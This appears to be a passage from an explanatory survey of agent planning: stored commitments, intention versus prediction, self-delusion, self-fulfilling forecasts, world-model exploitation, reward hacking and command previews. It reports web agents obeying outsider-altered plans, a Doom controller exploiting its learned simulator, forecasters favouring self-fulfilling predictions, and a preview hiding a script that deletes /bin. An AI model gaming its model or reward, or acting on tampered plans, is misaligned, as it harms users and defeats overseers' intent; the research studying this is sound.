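Deleting a one-time intention after acting prevents the agent from calling the insurance desk twice. However, Bei and colleagues acknowledge that acting doesn't guarantee that the goal has been met. If nobody answers the phone, the intention may already be gone. PLANEX1 instead kept a step available until the expected result appeared in the robot's model. This suits pushing a box, but if the step is a payment, the agent could pay more than once.

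### What a stored commitment should record

*Neither Layer Alone* (Shen, 2026) proposes that long-running agents store each intention as a commitment record. Each record would include the intended action, its status, the conditions under which it remains valid, the beliefs and earlier actions it depends on, its source, a review or expiry date, any doubts, and a history of revisions. The paper argues for this design and reports no experiments.

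Shen's main argument concerns an agent instructed to email a vendor after confirming approval. In one history the approval is current, and in another somebody has replaced it since the last session. If the stored note is the same in both, an agent that sees only the note must do the same thing in both, and Shen concludes that it will be wrong in at least one. This follows only if the agent can't check the approval again. Brooks's advice to treat the world as its own best model applies here too, because an agent that looks up the approval before emailing will be right in both cases. The note matters most for things the agent can't look up, such as who asked for the email and why, and for changes it wouldn't think to look for.

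Suppose a software agent writes "deploy after tests pass" on Monday, and by Thursday a colleague has removed four tests that covered payments. A fuller record might look like this:

| Field | Written on Monday | Found on Thursday |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Deploy version 2.1 | No change |
| Status | Pending | Pending |
| Valid if | All 40 tests in Monday's set pass | The set has 36 tests, and all pass |
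| Source | Sam's request | Sam hasn't withdrawn it |
| Expiry | Friday noon | Not yet reached |

An agent with only the original sentence runs the tests, sees them pass and deploys software whose payment code nobody has checked. A kernel containing the statement "tests pass" wouldn't help either, because the statement is true but its meaning has changed since Monday. With the fuller record, the agent can see that the condition referred to a different set of tests, and can ask Sam or restore the four missing tests.

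The record works here because its writer specified the tests. But a condition can also be too specific. If a colleague had only corrected a spelling mistake in one test, a rule requiring Monday's exact files would have stopped the deployment unnecessarily. The choice of conditions therefore also affects how bold or cautious the agent is.

The status can also be wrong. If the program shortens the context after the agent deploys but before the agent updates the record, the record will still list the deployment as pending in the next session. Shen recommends labelling every tool by whether repeating an action has additional effects and whether the agent can undo it. Setting a status field twice has the same result as setting it once, even if the change is permanent. Posting a comment twice leaves two comments, but the agent can delete one. The agent should need firm confirmation before any action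 that is unsafe to repeat and impossible to undo.

Anyone who can change a stored plan can also change what the agent does. In *Context manipulation attacks*, Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues (2025) found that web-browsing agents often follow plans that outsiders have altered, even when the agents have defences that stop most malicious instructions on web pages. This is also good evidence that such plans control behaviour, because changing the plan changed the agents' actions, as in the experiments on the Sokoban network. A source field would help the agent notice a change only if the outsider couldn't rewrite that field too, so the agent needs a way to verify the source without relying on the plan file.

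## Agents that confuse predictions, intentions and evidence

A stored plan can control what an agent does even if the events in it never happen. Suppose Rob leaves the mail room at nine because he is due to deliver coffee at ten, but the coffee shop burns down at half past nine. The delivery never happens, so it can't have caused him to leave. The cause was something that existed at nine, such as an entry on his to-do list. None of the mechanisms described so far needs a future event to affect the present, because each works through a representation that already exists.

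The effect of a representation depends on how the agent uses it. "Sam will have coffee at ten" could be a forecast, a commitment, or evidence for further conclusions. An agent that confuses these uses can make serious mistakes even if it is right about what its actions do.

### Two lists with the same words

*Intention* (Anscombe, 1957) begins by distinguishing a prediction of what one will do from an expression of intention to do it. A student who says "I am going to fail this exam" might be estimating her chances or announcing a plan. *A guide to Anscombe’s Intention, §§1-31* connects this difference with the kind of support a speaker could give. A prediction calls for evidence, such as poor marks in the last test, and an intention calls for a reason to act, such as a wish to annoy her parents.

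In Anscombe's best-known illustration, a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he puts in his basket. The two lists may end up identical. But if either list says butter and the basket contains margarine, the detective should correct his list, while the shopper should change what is in his basket, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998) explains. Philosophers now call this a difference in direction of fit.

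A prediction has the same direction of fit as the detective's list. If Rob's program predicted that Sam would have coffee at ten and Sam doesn't, the program should revise the prediction, and perhaps the world model that produced it. If Rob intended to deliver the coffee, the failure gives Rob a reason to go back to the shop.

If the shop has no butter, the man may cross it off his list because buying it has become impossible or isn't worth a trip to another shop, not because the list was false. Fulfilling an intention also requires more than the right outcome. If a colleague brings Sam a coffee, the prediction that Sam would have coffee was correct, but Rob hasn't carried out his intention to deliver it.

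Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), which introduced the idea that intentions save deliberation, also describes two other roles for them. An agent that intends to deliver coffee has to work out how to get some and rule out options that conflict with the delivery. Predicting the delivery requires neither. Suppose Rob's rollout includes both delivering the coffee and using a tenth of his battery, but he intends only the delivery. He will go back for another cup if he finds the first one missing, but he won't drain extra charge if the trip uses less than he predicted.

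Intentions and predictions still constrain each other. Bratman argues that it is irrational to intend something while believing one won't do it. But an intention doesn't require certainty of success. An absent-minded person can intend to stop at a bookshop on the way home while knowing he may cycle straight past it.

### Goals written as expectations

Some planning methods deliberately represent goals in the same form as beliefs. Planning as inference, which Donnarumma and colleagues used to model the prefrontal recordings, assumes that the agent has succeeded and works out which actions would best explain the success:

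p(action | success) ∝ p(success | action) × p(action)

This lets programmers plan using standard algorithms for probabilistic inference. When outcomes vary in quality, they can make the probability of "success" proportional to exp(reward), as Sergey Levine does in a 2018 tutorial, *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*.

Taken literally, the calculation makes an agent too optimistic. Suppose Rob can take a corridor, which always costs 2, or a lift, which costs nothing half the time and 10 when it gets stuck. The lift costs 5 on average, so the corridor is better. But the corridor scores exp(−2), or about 0.14, while the lift scores 0.5 × exp(0) + 0.5 × exp(−10), or about 0.50. If both routes were equally likely beforehand, the calculation gives the lift a probability of 79%. This is the probability that Rob took the lift given that everything went well, and things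 go best when the lift works. Levine's remedy is to hold the transition function fixed during the inference, so that the agent can adjust its actions but can't assume good luck. The lift then scores exp(−5), and the corridor's probability rises to 95%.

Active inference, a theory that the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed with colleagues, describes goals as expectations. An animal that needs a body temperature of 37 degrees expects to observe that temperature, and acts to reduce any mismatch. To raise an arm, the brain predicts the sensations of a raised arm, and reflexes move the arm until the prediction is correct. To choose between longer plans, the agent compares the observations that each plan would produce with the observations it prefers. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, note that for some standard decision problems,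 active inference can be seen as equivalent to planning as inference.

One objection is that treating goals as expectations removes the difference between wanting and believing. Someone lost in a desert has overwhelming evidence that she will be thirsty. If her goal of having water is an expectation, the evidence should make her abandon it, and if the evidence can't change it, it hardly seems to be an expectation. Yon, Heyes and Press made a related criticism in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* (2020), that theories of this kind have trouble accounting for beliefs and desires separately.

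*Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology* (Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer, 2022) argues that the models used for planning keep beliefs and desires separate. One set of probabilities describes the current situation and the likely results of each plan, and the agent updates it with new evidence. Another describes the observations the agent prefers, and evidence about the present does not change it. Although both are probability distributions, they have opposite directions of fit, since the agent revises the first to match the world and acts to make the world match the second.

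This reply works well for planning but is less convincing for the raised arm, where one prediction serves as both forecast and command, and the brain has to give less weight to the evidence that the arm hasn't moved yet. For a software agent, it matters in practice whether the program keeps the two sets of numbers separate. Dreamer 4 does this by keeping information about the agent's task out of the part of the network that predicts the world.

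### Treating a choice as a clue

An agent can also mistake its own action for evidence. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this with a game in which a prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and a frog is in the other. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from records of the expert's games, which list the box the expert opened and what was in it, but not how the expert knew.

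The model makes excellent predictions. Before the expert moves, it gives each box a probability of 0.5. If the expert opens box 1, the model concludes that the prize is there:

P(prize in 1 | expert opens 1) = (1 × 0.5) / (1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5) = 1

Now the model has to play the game itself by imitating the expert. It has no information about where the prize is, so it picks a box at random, say box 1. If the program adds this choice to the record as if the expert had made it, the same calculation makes the model assign probability 1 to the prize being in box 1. It would have done the same for box 2 if it had picked that box. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

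The correct method treats the choice as an intervention. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, explain the difference between observing an action and intervening with a lawn sprinkler whose use depends on the season. A sprinkler that is already running is evidence about the time of year, but a farmer learns nothing about the season by turning it on. The notation do(a) marks an action the agent has set in this way. In the box game, the calculation leaves out the expert's habits because they didn't influence the choice.

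| After the model picks box 1 | Choice treated as evidence | Choice treated as an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the prize is in box 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Predicted chance of getting the prize | 1 | 0.5 |
| Actual chance of getting the prize | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The agent can still learn from what its action reveals. If it opens box 1 and finds a frog, it should conclude that the prize is in box 2. It also has to know the causal order of events. If somebody put the prize in whichever box the agent had chosen, the agent should assign probability 1 to the prize being there.

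The brain seems to face a similar problem. Ortega and colleagues point out that when the brain sends a command to the muscles, it also sends a copy to the sensory system, which can then distinguish the effects of the body's own movements from outside events. Researchers have suggested that this is why people can't tickle themselves.

Self-delusion can cause an agent to keep making bad choices over many rounds. In a second example, the agent chooses repeatedly among five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The expert chooses the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%.

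Suppose the agent starts with no preference, tries machine 3 and wins nothing. The loss is three times as likely if machine 3 is not the best, so the agent's confidence in it should fall from 20% to about 8%. But an agent that treats its own choice as an expert's also reasons that experts are six times as likely to choose machine 3 if it is the best. Together, these two factors double the odds that machine 3 is the best, so the agent's confidence rises to 33% despite the loss.

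Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 rounds for each method. Two of the three agents that treated their own choices as evidence settled on the wrong machine. The agents that treated their choices as interventions explored more, and in the last five rounds of each run they chose the best machine 14 times out of 15 in total.

### When the error disappears

The error depends on a fact, hidden from the model, that influenced both the expert's choices and the results. If the model can see where the prize is, its choice of box adds no information, and treating it as evidence does no harm. The same is true if the model's other observations reveal the hidden fact, as they often do in practice. For example, a driving program that can see the road has less need to guess why a human driver braked. If the fact stays hidden, extra recordings of the expert don't help, because every recording shows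 the expert opening a box and finding a prize.

One remedy is to keep the expert available during training. The agent makes its own choice, the expert shows what it would have done, and training adjusts the agent's choice towards the expert's. The game then continues from what the agent did, so the agent learns that its own guesses don't reveal hidden facts. This doesn't work with recordings alone, because a recording can't show what would have happened after the agent departs from the recorded game.

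Language models can make the same error because they read their own output in the same form as text written by people. Douglas and colleagues imagine a model answering a question about a research paper whose author it doesn't know. It guesses "Maxwell". When it predicts the next token, its input includes a statement that Maxwell wrote the paper, and people who write such statements usually know who the author is. The model may then treat its guess as a fact and base the rest of its answer on it.

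Douglas and colleagues also tested whether further training on a model's own actions, without an expert, would help. Their game uses a padlock with 15 switches. The first ten settings of the code are the same in every game, but the last five vary, and the experts in the training records always know all 15. A small transformer trained on these records can therefore learn the first ten settings but has to guess the rest. After guessing, it predicts that the padlock will be open, because the padlock was always open when an expert had finished.

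The researchers then had the model play, labelled its unsuccessful games as failures, and trained it on the results. They measured its delusion by how far its predictions about the padlock were from the true probabilities. This measure fell from 1.39 to 0.18, but the model's accuracy at finding the code barely changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%. The model had mainly learned to recognise when its guesses hadn't worked. A model trained from scratch on random play, without expert games, was only 0.05% accurate, so the expert records were still useful.

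In the padlock game, the environment labelled the failed attempts, and those labels are essential. Ortega and colleagues warn that if a model later trains on web pages that include its own text, the training will only confirm its mistakes. If that text included an invented author's name, for example, nothing on the page would mark the name as false.

Douglas and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning on a language model's own outputs also reduces self-delusion, but they tested the idea only on small models and simple games.

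### Forecasting what one should be deciding

An agent built from a predictor may also forecast its own later actions when it should be choosing them. Douglas and colleagues call the resulting fault predictor-policy incoherence. In their example, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. The best strategy is to play three diamonds, which always wins. Starting with a heart wins half the time, whatever follows. Starting with a diamond but playing a heart later always loses.

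Suppose a model learns from players who choose at random, and then picks its first card by sampling from its predictions of what a winner would play first. Half the players start with a heart and half of those win, which is a quarter of all players. The other half start with a diamond, but only a quarter of them play the two more diamonds they need to win, which is an eighth of all players. Two-thirds of the winners therefore started with a heart, so the model starts with a heart two-thirds of the time.

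This describes the other players accurately, but it is bad advice for the model, which would always follow a first diamond with two more if it evaluated its options the same way in each round. The model avoids a good plan because it predicts that the later steps will go as badly as they did for other people. It lacks an intention in Bratman's sense. A person who has settled on three diamonds can rely on the later choices when making the first, without consulting statistics about how people usually play.

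Further training helps here too. If the model repeatedly learns from its own winning games, the share of games it starts with a diamond rises from a third to a half, then two-thirds, then four-fifths. Douglas and colleagues prove that such a process approaches an optimal policy in any finite game of this general type, provided the original players sometimes tried every action. They also trained a small model on every possible game of noughts and crosses, had it play as a winner would, and retrained it twice on its own games. Against a random opponent, its average score when moving first rose from 0.71 to 0.83, where 1 is a win and 0.5 a draw. However, their measure of incoherence didn't fall steadily, and the theorem shows only that it disappears in the limit.

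### Committing to states that cannot be reached

Many planning agents use a generator, a network that proposes future states to aim for or pass through. It may propose states the agent can't reach, and the agent may commit to them anyway. *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues, 2025) sorts these proposed states, or targets, by whether the agent could ever reach them. The examples below use Rob's world, in which nothing can make Sam want coffee again once he has had some.

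| Kind of target | Example | Mistake the agent may make |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable | Rob is at the coffee shop | Rejecting it and choosing something riskier |
| Not a possible state | Rob is in two rooms at once | Planning to go through it |
| Possible, but out of reach from here | After the delivery, Sam still wants his coffee | Planning to go through it |

The last kind of state is easy to overlook because it looks normal, and the agent may even have been in it before. Whether it is a sensible target depends on where the agent starts.

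In his thesis, Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, separates hallucination, generating a false belief, from delusion, being unable to reject one. He and his colleagues don't try to stop the generator from hallucinating. They add a feasibility evaluator, a second network that estimates how many steps the agent would need to reach a target g from a state s. It learns from a simple rule:

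D(s, g) = 1 + D(s′, g)

Here s′ is the next state. D is 0 once the agent has reached the target, and infinite if the episode ends first. Suppose the target is Sam's office. From the coffee shop, one move away, D is 1, and from the mail room, one move farther, it is 1 + 1 = 2. If no state leads to the target, no 0 enters the calculation, so each round of training pushes the estimate higher. The evaluator outputs probabilities for different numbers of steps, so the same network can estimate whether a target is reachable in one step or in ten.

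The evaluator needs examples of impossible targets. The usual training method treats a state the agent reached as if it had been the target, so every target in the training data is reachable. Zhao and colleagues take half their examples from the same episode, a quarter from other episodes of the same task, which supply normal states that are out of reach, and a quarter from the generator, which supplies impossible ones.

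The researchers tested the evaluator in two grid worlds, where they could calculate the true distances. In SwordShieldMonster, the agent must collect a sword and a shield, in either order, and then reach a monster without stepping in lava. It can't put either item down, so once it has the sword, every state without the sword is out of reach. In RandDistShift, the agent starts with both items and only has to cross the lava field, so the only unreachable targets are impossible states. They trained the planning agents on 50 layouts and tested them on new ones, some of which had more lava.

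In SwordShieldMonster, about 3% of the targets that the generator proposed were impossible states and about 5% were possible but out of reach. How much these errors matter depends on how the agent plans. Skipper, one of the agents tested, considers several subgoals and can switch to another if one fails. LEAP builds a single chain of subgoals, so one unreachable subgoal makes the whole chain fail. If 8% of targets are unreachable, a random chain of three has about a 22% chance of containing at least one. The risk for LEAP may be higher because it searches for short routes, and a route through an unreachable target can look very short.

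With the evaluator, both agents chose unreachable subgoals significantly less often and did better on new layouts. The evaluator also helped a version of Dyna, an older design that, like Dreamer, learns from imagined steps. It discarded any imagined step whose result had less than a 5% chance of being reachable in one move, which improved Dyna's estimates of future reward and its performance. Zhao and colleagues report the gains as learning curves averaged over 20 training runs. The best mixture of training examples varied. For Skipper, examples from other episodes helped most in SwordShieldMonster, and examples from the generator helped most in RandDistShift.

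These results come from small grids. Zhao and colleagues also adapted the evaluator for DreamerV2 but didn't have enough computing power to produce results. DreamerV2 has no simple way to check whether the agent has reached an imagined latent state, so they had to decide how similar two states must be to count as the same.

The evaluator enforces Bratman's basic requirement that an agent shouldn't intend to do what it has good reason to think impossible. It checks only whether the agent can reach a target, so a target that passes may still be a bad one.

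### Predictions that help to bring about what they predict

In the examples so far, the agents' mistakes haven't changed the facts, so the prize stays where it was even if an agent's model is wrong about its location. But a published prediction can change the outcome it predicts, because people read it and react.

In Abram Demski's story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), a company is building a machine to answer any question about the future. An intern objects that the machine can't be a passive observer if everybody uses it. If it predicts that shares will rise, people will buy them, and their buying will raise the price. Several answers might each come true if the machine gave it, so something has to determine which one the machine gives.

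Suppose a forecasting service publishes the chance that Rob's coffee shop will close this month. If the forecast is below 50%, suppliers carry on as usual and the chance is 20%. If it is 50% or more, they demand cash in advance and the chance rises to 95%. Forecasts of 20% and 95% are both correct, but they score differently under squared error, a common way of scoring forecasts. The expected squared error of a correct forecast p is p(1 − p), which is 0.16 for the 20% forecast and about 0.05 for the 95% forecast. The service gets a better score by publishing the forecast that will probably close the shop, because a nearly certain event is easier to predict.

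*Performative Prediction* (2020), by Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, gave a general theory of the subject. It calls a model performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that results from using it, so that retraining on that data wouldn't change it. A performatively optimal model, which may be a different one, has the lowest error after accounting for its own influence on the data. Suppose people's reaction now grows steadily with the forecast, so that a forecast of q makes the actual chance of closure 0.3 + 0.5q.

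| Published forecast | Actual chance of closure | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 0.28 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.24 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.20 |

If the service starts at 20% and retrains on what happens, its forecasts rise to 40%, 50%, 55% and on towards 60%, the stable forecast. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles down like this if the reaction to the model is weak enough, given the shape of the error function. Here, a one-point change in the forecast must change the outcome by less than one point. The optimal forecast is 100%. It overstates the real chance, which is then 80%, but reduces the error by making closure more likely.

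The forecast the service ends up with depends on how its developers train it. Ordinary retraining treats each batch of outcomes as fixed and gives the service no credit for having influenced them. It can still reinforce a self-fulfilling forecast, but it doesn't search for one. If the developers instead try out many versions and keep whichever scores best in use, they will favour versions that push events in a predictable direction. This can happen even if nobody gives the service a goal that concerns the coffee shop and the service doesn't represent its own influence.

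A good accuracy record doesn't show that a predictor is passive, because an error score has no direction of fit. The squared difference between a forecast and an outcome shrinks whether the forecast moves towards the outcome or the outcome moves towards the forecast. Anscombe's detective, who lists what a shopper buys, could also make his list accurate by slipping butter into the shopper's basket.

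One way to avoid rewarding a system for predictions that influence their own outcomes is to score only the predictions nobody reads. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rorke, 2017) proposes a system that occasionally hides its answer at random and learns only from those occasions, when the answer can't have influenced the outcome. The drawback is that its answers describe what would happen if nobody saw them. This makes no difference when predicting tomorrow's rain, but a forecast for the coffee shop would describe a month in which its suppliers hadn't read the forecast.

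## Harm from acting on wrong predictions

An agent that keeps its predictions, intentions and evidence separate can still do harm if its world model is wrong about the effects of its actions. *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) describes the best-known example. An agent trained entirely inside a learned simulator of a video game found a way to survive that doesn't work in the real game.

### Fireballs that never came

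In one Doom scenario, monsters on the far side of a room shoot fireballs at the player. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, or about a minute. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 episodes of random play and trained a world model to predict the next latent state and whether the player would die. They then trained a small controller, with 1,088 parameters, to survive as long as possible in the model's simulation of the game.

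In early experiments, the controller learned to move in ways that stopped the simulated monsters from firing at all in some rollouts. If a fireball started to form, the controller could make it vanish by moving in a particular way. Ha and Schmidhuber suggest this happened partly because the world model only approximates the game and is often wrong about situations unlike those in its training data. They also suggest it happened because the controller received the world model's internal state as input, which is much like letting a player read the game engine's memory. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which retells the case, describes such an agent as optimising against the quirks of a neural network.

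Ha and Schmidhuber added randomness to their world model to make its errors harder to exploit. The model predicts several possible next states with different probabilities, and a setting called the temperature controls how often it picks the less likely ones. At high temperatures the fireballs move unpredictably, and the player sometimes dies for no apparent reason.

| Temperature | Average score in the simulator | Average score in the real game |
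|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

For comparison, random play scored 210 in the real game, and the best entry on a public leaderboard scored 820. At a temperature of 0.10, the controller had no need to exploit flaws in the simulator and nothing to learn, because the simulated monsters failed to fire whatever it did. At 1.30, the simulator was becoming too difficult to learn from.

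The controllers that scored highest in the simulator did worst in the real game, so Ha and Schmidhuber had to test controllers in the real game to find the best temperature.

### A shortcut that the model overrates

Suppose Rob can deliver Sam's coffee by the corridor, which always works and is worth 5, or take a shortcut across a wet floor. If the shortcut works, the coffee arrives hot, which is worth 10. The shortcut works only 20% of the time, and a failed delivery is worth nothing, but Rob's world model predicts a 90% chance of success.

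| Course | Value according to the world model | Real value |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 5 | 5 |
| Shortcut | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0.2 × 10 = 2 |

Rob takes the shortcut and loses 3 on average. This is a value inversion, in which the world model ranks two options in the opposite order to reality. A large error doesn't always cause an inversion. If the world model put the chance at 45%, more than twice the true figure, the shortcut would seem to be worth 4.5 and Rob would still use the corridor.

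Choosing the course that looks best tends to select the errors that cause inversions. Suppose Rob has many possible shortcuts, each really worth 2, and his world model wrongly rates a random 1% of them at 9. If he considers one shortcut, there is a 1% chance that it looks better than the corridor. If he compares 100, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%, and with 500 it is over 99%. The world model is right about 99% of shortcuts in every case, but Rob acts on the option that looks best, so he may take a shortcut that the model overrates but never one that it underrates.

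Training a policy inside a simulator has a similar effect, because it reinforces whatever behaviour the simulator overrates. It can also lead the agent away from the situations the data covers. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 163 works, distinguishes this shift, which the agent's own optimisation causes, from changes in the environment itself. It also cites evidence that better one-step predictions don't necessarily lead to better control.

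### How errors grow over a rollout

Errors can also build up when an agent considers only one course of action. If each predicted step has a 99% chance of being right, and errors are independent, the chance that all 50 steps of a rollout are right is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

If a world model is 99% accurate at each step and its errors are independent, it has a 37% chance of predicting 100 steps in a row correctly. To have a 95% chance of getting 50 steps right, it would need to be about 99.9% accurate at each step.

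Real errors are rarely independent, because each step of a rollout starts from the previous prediction. One mistake can produce a situation unlike anything in the training data, where further mistakes are more likely. Other mistakes make no difference to the result. For example, Rob may still put the cup on the desk if the predicted position of his arm is a millimetre off. Wang and colleagues therefore suggest looking for "decision-critical" errors, such as those that change which plan looks safest, instead of treating all errors as equally important.

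A world model's errors grow as it predicts further ahead, so its distant predictions may be too high or too low. An agent that searches for the best plan tends to choose one whose outcome the model has overestimated. An agent that compares thousands of long rollouts faces both problems.

### Why exploitation is almost unavoidable

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) uses value inversions to define model exploitation. Let T be the real transition function and T′ the world model's. J_T(π) is the total discounted reward that policy π earns on average under T. T and T′ are exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

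J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π)

If π takes the corridor and π′ takes the shortcut, π scores higher in reality (5 > 2) but π′ scores higher in the world model (9 > 5), so Rob's model is exploitable. The definition requires only that such a pair exists, whether or not the agent would choose either policy.

The paper's main theorem is that, on a large enough set of policies, every pair of transition functions is exploitable except in two cases. In the first, at least one function is "trivial", meaning that it gives every policy the same value. In the second, the two functions are "equivalent", meaning that they rank all policies identically, including ties, though the world model's probabilities may still be wrong.

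A set of policies is large enough if it contains some policy along with every slight variation of it. For example, it might include a policy in which Rob leaves the mail room clockwise 70% of the time, others in which he does so 69.9% or 70.1% of the time, and similar variations for each of his other choices. The set of all randomised policies meets this condition, as do the set of all policies that earn close to the best possible reward and the set of all nearly deterministic policies. Ruling out bad or erratic behaviour therefore doesn't avoid the problem.

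The theorem shows that, for these large sets, a world model with a different ranking must put some policies in the wrong order unless it treats all policies as tied. Such a model can't avoid reversing a real preference by treating policies as tied only when it can't separate them.

The proof uses small changes to a policy. Suppose Rob's policy has two adjustable probabilities. According to his world model, raising the first slightly adds 3 units of value, and raising the second by the same amount adds 1. In reality, the gains are 1 and 3. If Rob raises the first and lowers the second by that amount, his world model predicts a gain of 2, but he actually loses 2. The policies before and after the change therefore form an inverted pair.

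An adjustment like this is impossible only if every small change affects the predicted and real values in the same proportion. The proof shows that if this is true throughout even a small region of policies, the two rankings must agree everywhere.

### How this relates to reward hacking

Reward hacking occurs when an agent scores well on the reward its designers specified but does badly by the standard they intended. A 2022 paper by Skalse and colleagues defined it as an inversion between two reward functions. The new paper replaces the reward functions with transition functions and proves both results together.

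Constructing a suitable second reward function can turn any case of model exploitation into reward hacking, but the reverse isn't always possible. Suppose Rob's stated reward is for pressing a green button, but his designers wanted him to press a red one. He can hack this reward, but he can't exploit a world model, because the reward depends only on which button he presses, not on what happens next.

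The two problems also differ when an agent has only a short list of policies. Skalse and colleagues showed that, with minor exceptions, designers can always find a different, useful reward function that causes no inversions on such a list. The new paper shows that this guarantee doesn't extend to world models. However, its counterexample is harmless, because every possible world model ranks the three policies correctly. So a short list can be safe, but the paper doesn't establish exactly when.

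The theorem assumes finite numbers of states and actions, and that every state is reachable. It doesn't yet cover environments with continuous or hidden states, where most robots with cameras operate. It also doesn't establish how likely an agent is to find an inverted pair, or how much harm would follow. The difference in reward might be a billionth of a point. Even a large difference measures harm only as well as the reward function does, so the same loss of reward could correspond to a minor inconvenience or a fire.

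### How far ahead an agent can safely plan

The paper also defines a version of exploitability with a tolerance, ε, because tiny inversions may not matter. A world model is ε-exploitable if it rates one policy more than ε above another whose true value is more than ε higher. Rob's world model rates the shortcut 4 above the corridor, but the corridor's true value is 3 higher, so this inversion counts for any tolerance below 3.

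The other quantity, δ, is the world model's largest error across all states and actions. The error for a given state and action is the amount of probability the model assigns to the wrong next states. For Rob's shortcut, this error is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7.

If rewards range from 0 to 1 per step, no inversion can exceed the tolerance as long as the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is no longer than the safe horizon:

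H = ((1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)) / 2

Here γ is the discount, so a discount of 0.9 gives an effective horizon of 10 steps.

| Largest error δ | Tolerated inversion ε | Safe horizon H |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 4.2 steps |
| 0.01 | 1 | 11 steps |
| 0.01 | 4 | 22.6 steps |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 101 steps |

In a simple case that corresponds to the second row, a machine earns 1 point per step while it runs. One button keeps it running, and the other has a 1% chance of shutting it down for good, but the world model swaps the two buttons. With an effective horizon of 11, always pressing the harmless button is worth 11 points and always pressing the other is worth 10, so the inversion is 1. With an effective horizon of 101, the values are 101 and 50.5. The paper uses an example of this kind to prove that every longer horizon is unsafe for some world model with the same δ.

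A simpler but stricter rule is to keep the effective horizon below √(ε/δ). Under this rule, an agent that plans ten times as far ahead with the same tolerance needs a world model with a hundredth of the error.

DreamerV3's discount of 0.997 gives an effective horizon of about 333 steps. Its 16-step rollouts don't shorten this horizon, because the critic estimates the rewards that come after them. δ would have to be about 0.0003 to guarantee that no inversion exceeds a tenth of the maximum possible score at that horizon. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to Dreamer, because its observations don't reveal the full state, but this value shows how demanding a worst-case guarantee is.

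The formula is also hard to use in practice because δ depends on the single worst prediction in any state, which makes it hard to estimate from average accuracy. Beyond the safe horizon, the guarantee no longer rules out harm, but a particular world model may still cause none.

### Previewing commands before running them

Some world models predict the text a computer's terminal will display, given a command and a record of earlier ones. A software agent could use such a model to preview a command's output before deciding whether to run it. In *False Prophets*, Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues (2026) tested how far these previews can be trusted. They knew of no publicly available agent that yet relied on such previews.

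In one example, an ordinary clean-up script deletes old files from a folder whose location depends on a variable, a named value stored on the computer. On the automated build service GitHub Actions, this variable contains the location of the project. The world model predicts the result as if the variable were also set on the agent's own computer, so the preview looks harmless. But the variable is unset there. Without that part of the location, the command refers to the system folder of the same name, /bin, and deletes the essential programs stored in it.

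To test for such errors, Imgrund and colleagues had a language model write 700 short scripts, 100 in each of seven difficult categories. They ran each script in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it could do no damage, and limited it to 30 seconds and 512 megabytes of memory. They then asked two world models, Qwen-AgentWorld with 35 billion parameters and Meta's Code World Model with 32 billion, to predict each script's exact output. The table shows how often the predictions were wrong.

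| What made the script difficult | Qwen-AgentWorld | Code World Model |
|---|---|---|
| It depended on the clock, network or devices | 95% | 89% |
| Its output was very long | 75% | 84% |
| It depended on chance or on which process finished first | 69% | 91% |
| It depended on the installed software version | 59% | 91% |
| It needed a lot of time or memory | 52% | 69% |
| It looked like a familiar routine but behaved differently | 9% | 69% |
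| Its comments contained irrelevant instructions | 4% | 45% |
| All 700 scripts | 52% | 77% |

The researchers chose difficult cases on purpose, and a prediction had to match exactly, so a time that was one second out would count as a failure. They also didn't measure how often an agent would go on to do something damaging. These figures therefore aren't estimates of how often previews would cause harm.

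More worryingly, Qwen-AgentWorld and Code World Model were least reliable when a script failed, which is when a warning would have been most useful. Both models predicted each script's exit code, a number that shows whether the script succeeded. Qwen-AgentWorld was right for 97% of the 612 scripts that finished normally, 49% of the 75 that ran out of time or memory, and 31% of the 13 that ended in an error. Code World Model's figures were 88%, 1% and 8%. Across all 700 scripts, Qwen-AgentWorld was right 91% of the time and Code World Model 77%, while always predicting success would have been right about 87% of the time.

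In a further test with a one-hour limit, both models also underestimated the running time in 95% of cases. They often predicted less than a second for scripts that took tens of minutes.

### Which errors better models could fix

Imgrund and colleagues regard four of the seven kinds of difficulty as fundamental, including predicting how long a program will run. A program that could do this correctly for every program could also tell whether each one would ever stop, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. A world model may still be right about most ordinary programs, but it can't guarantee a correct answer for every program.

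Chance is another fundamental difficulty. If three processes run at once and the result depends on which finishes first, a single prediction may be wrong however good the model is. The other two come from missing information, one about the installed software and the other about the state of the network and other outside systems. In one test, both world models predicted that a standard command would succeed with a recently added option. That would have been correct on an up-to-date computer, but the sandbox had an older version of the command, so it failed.

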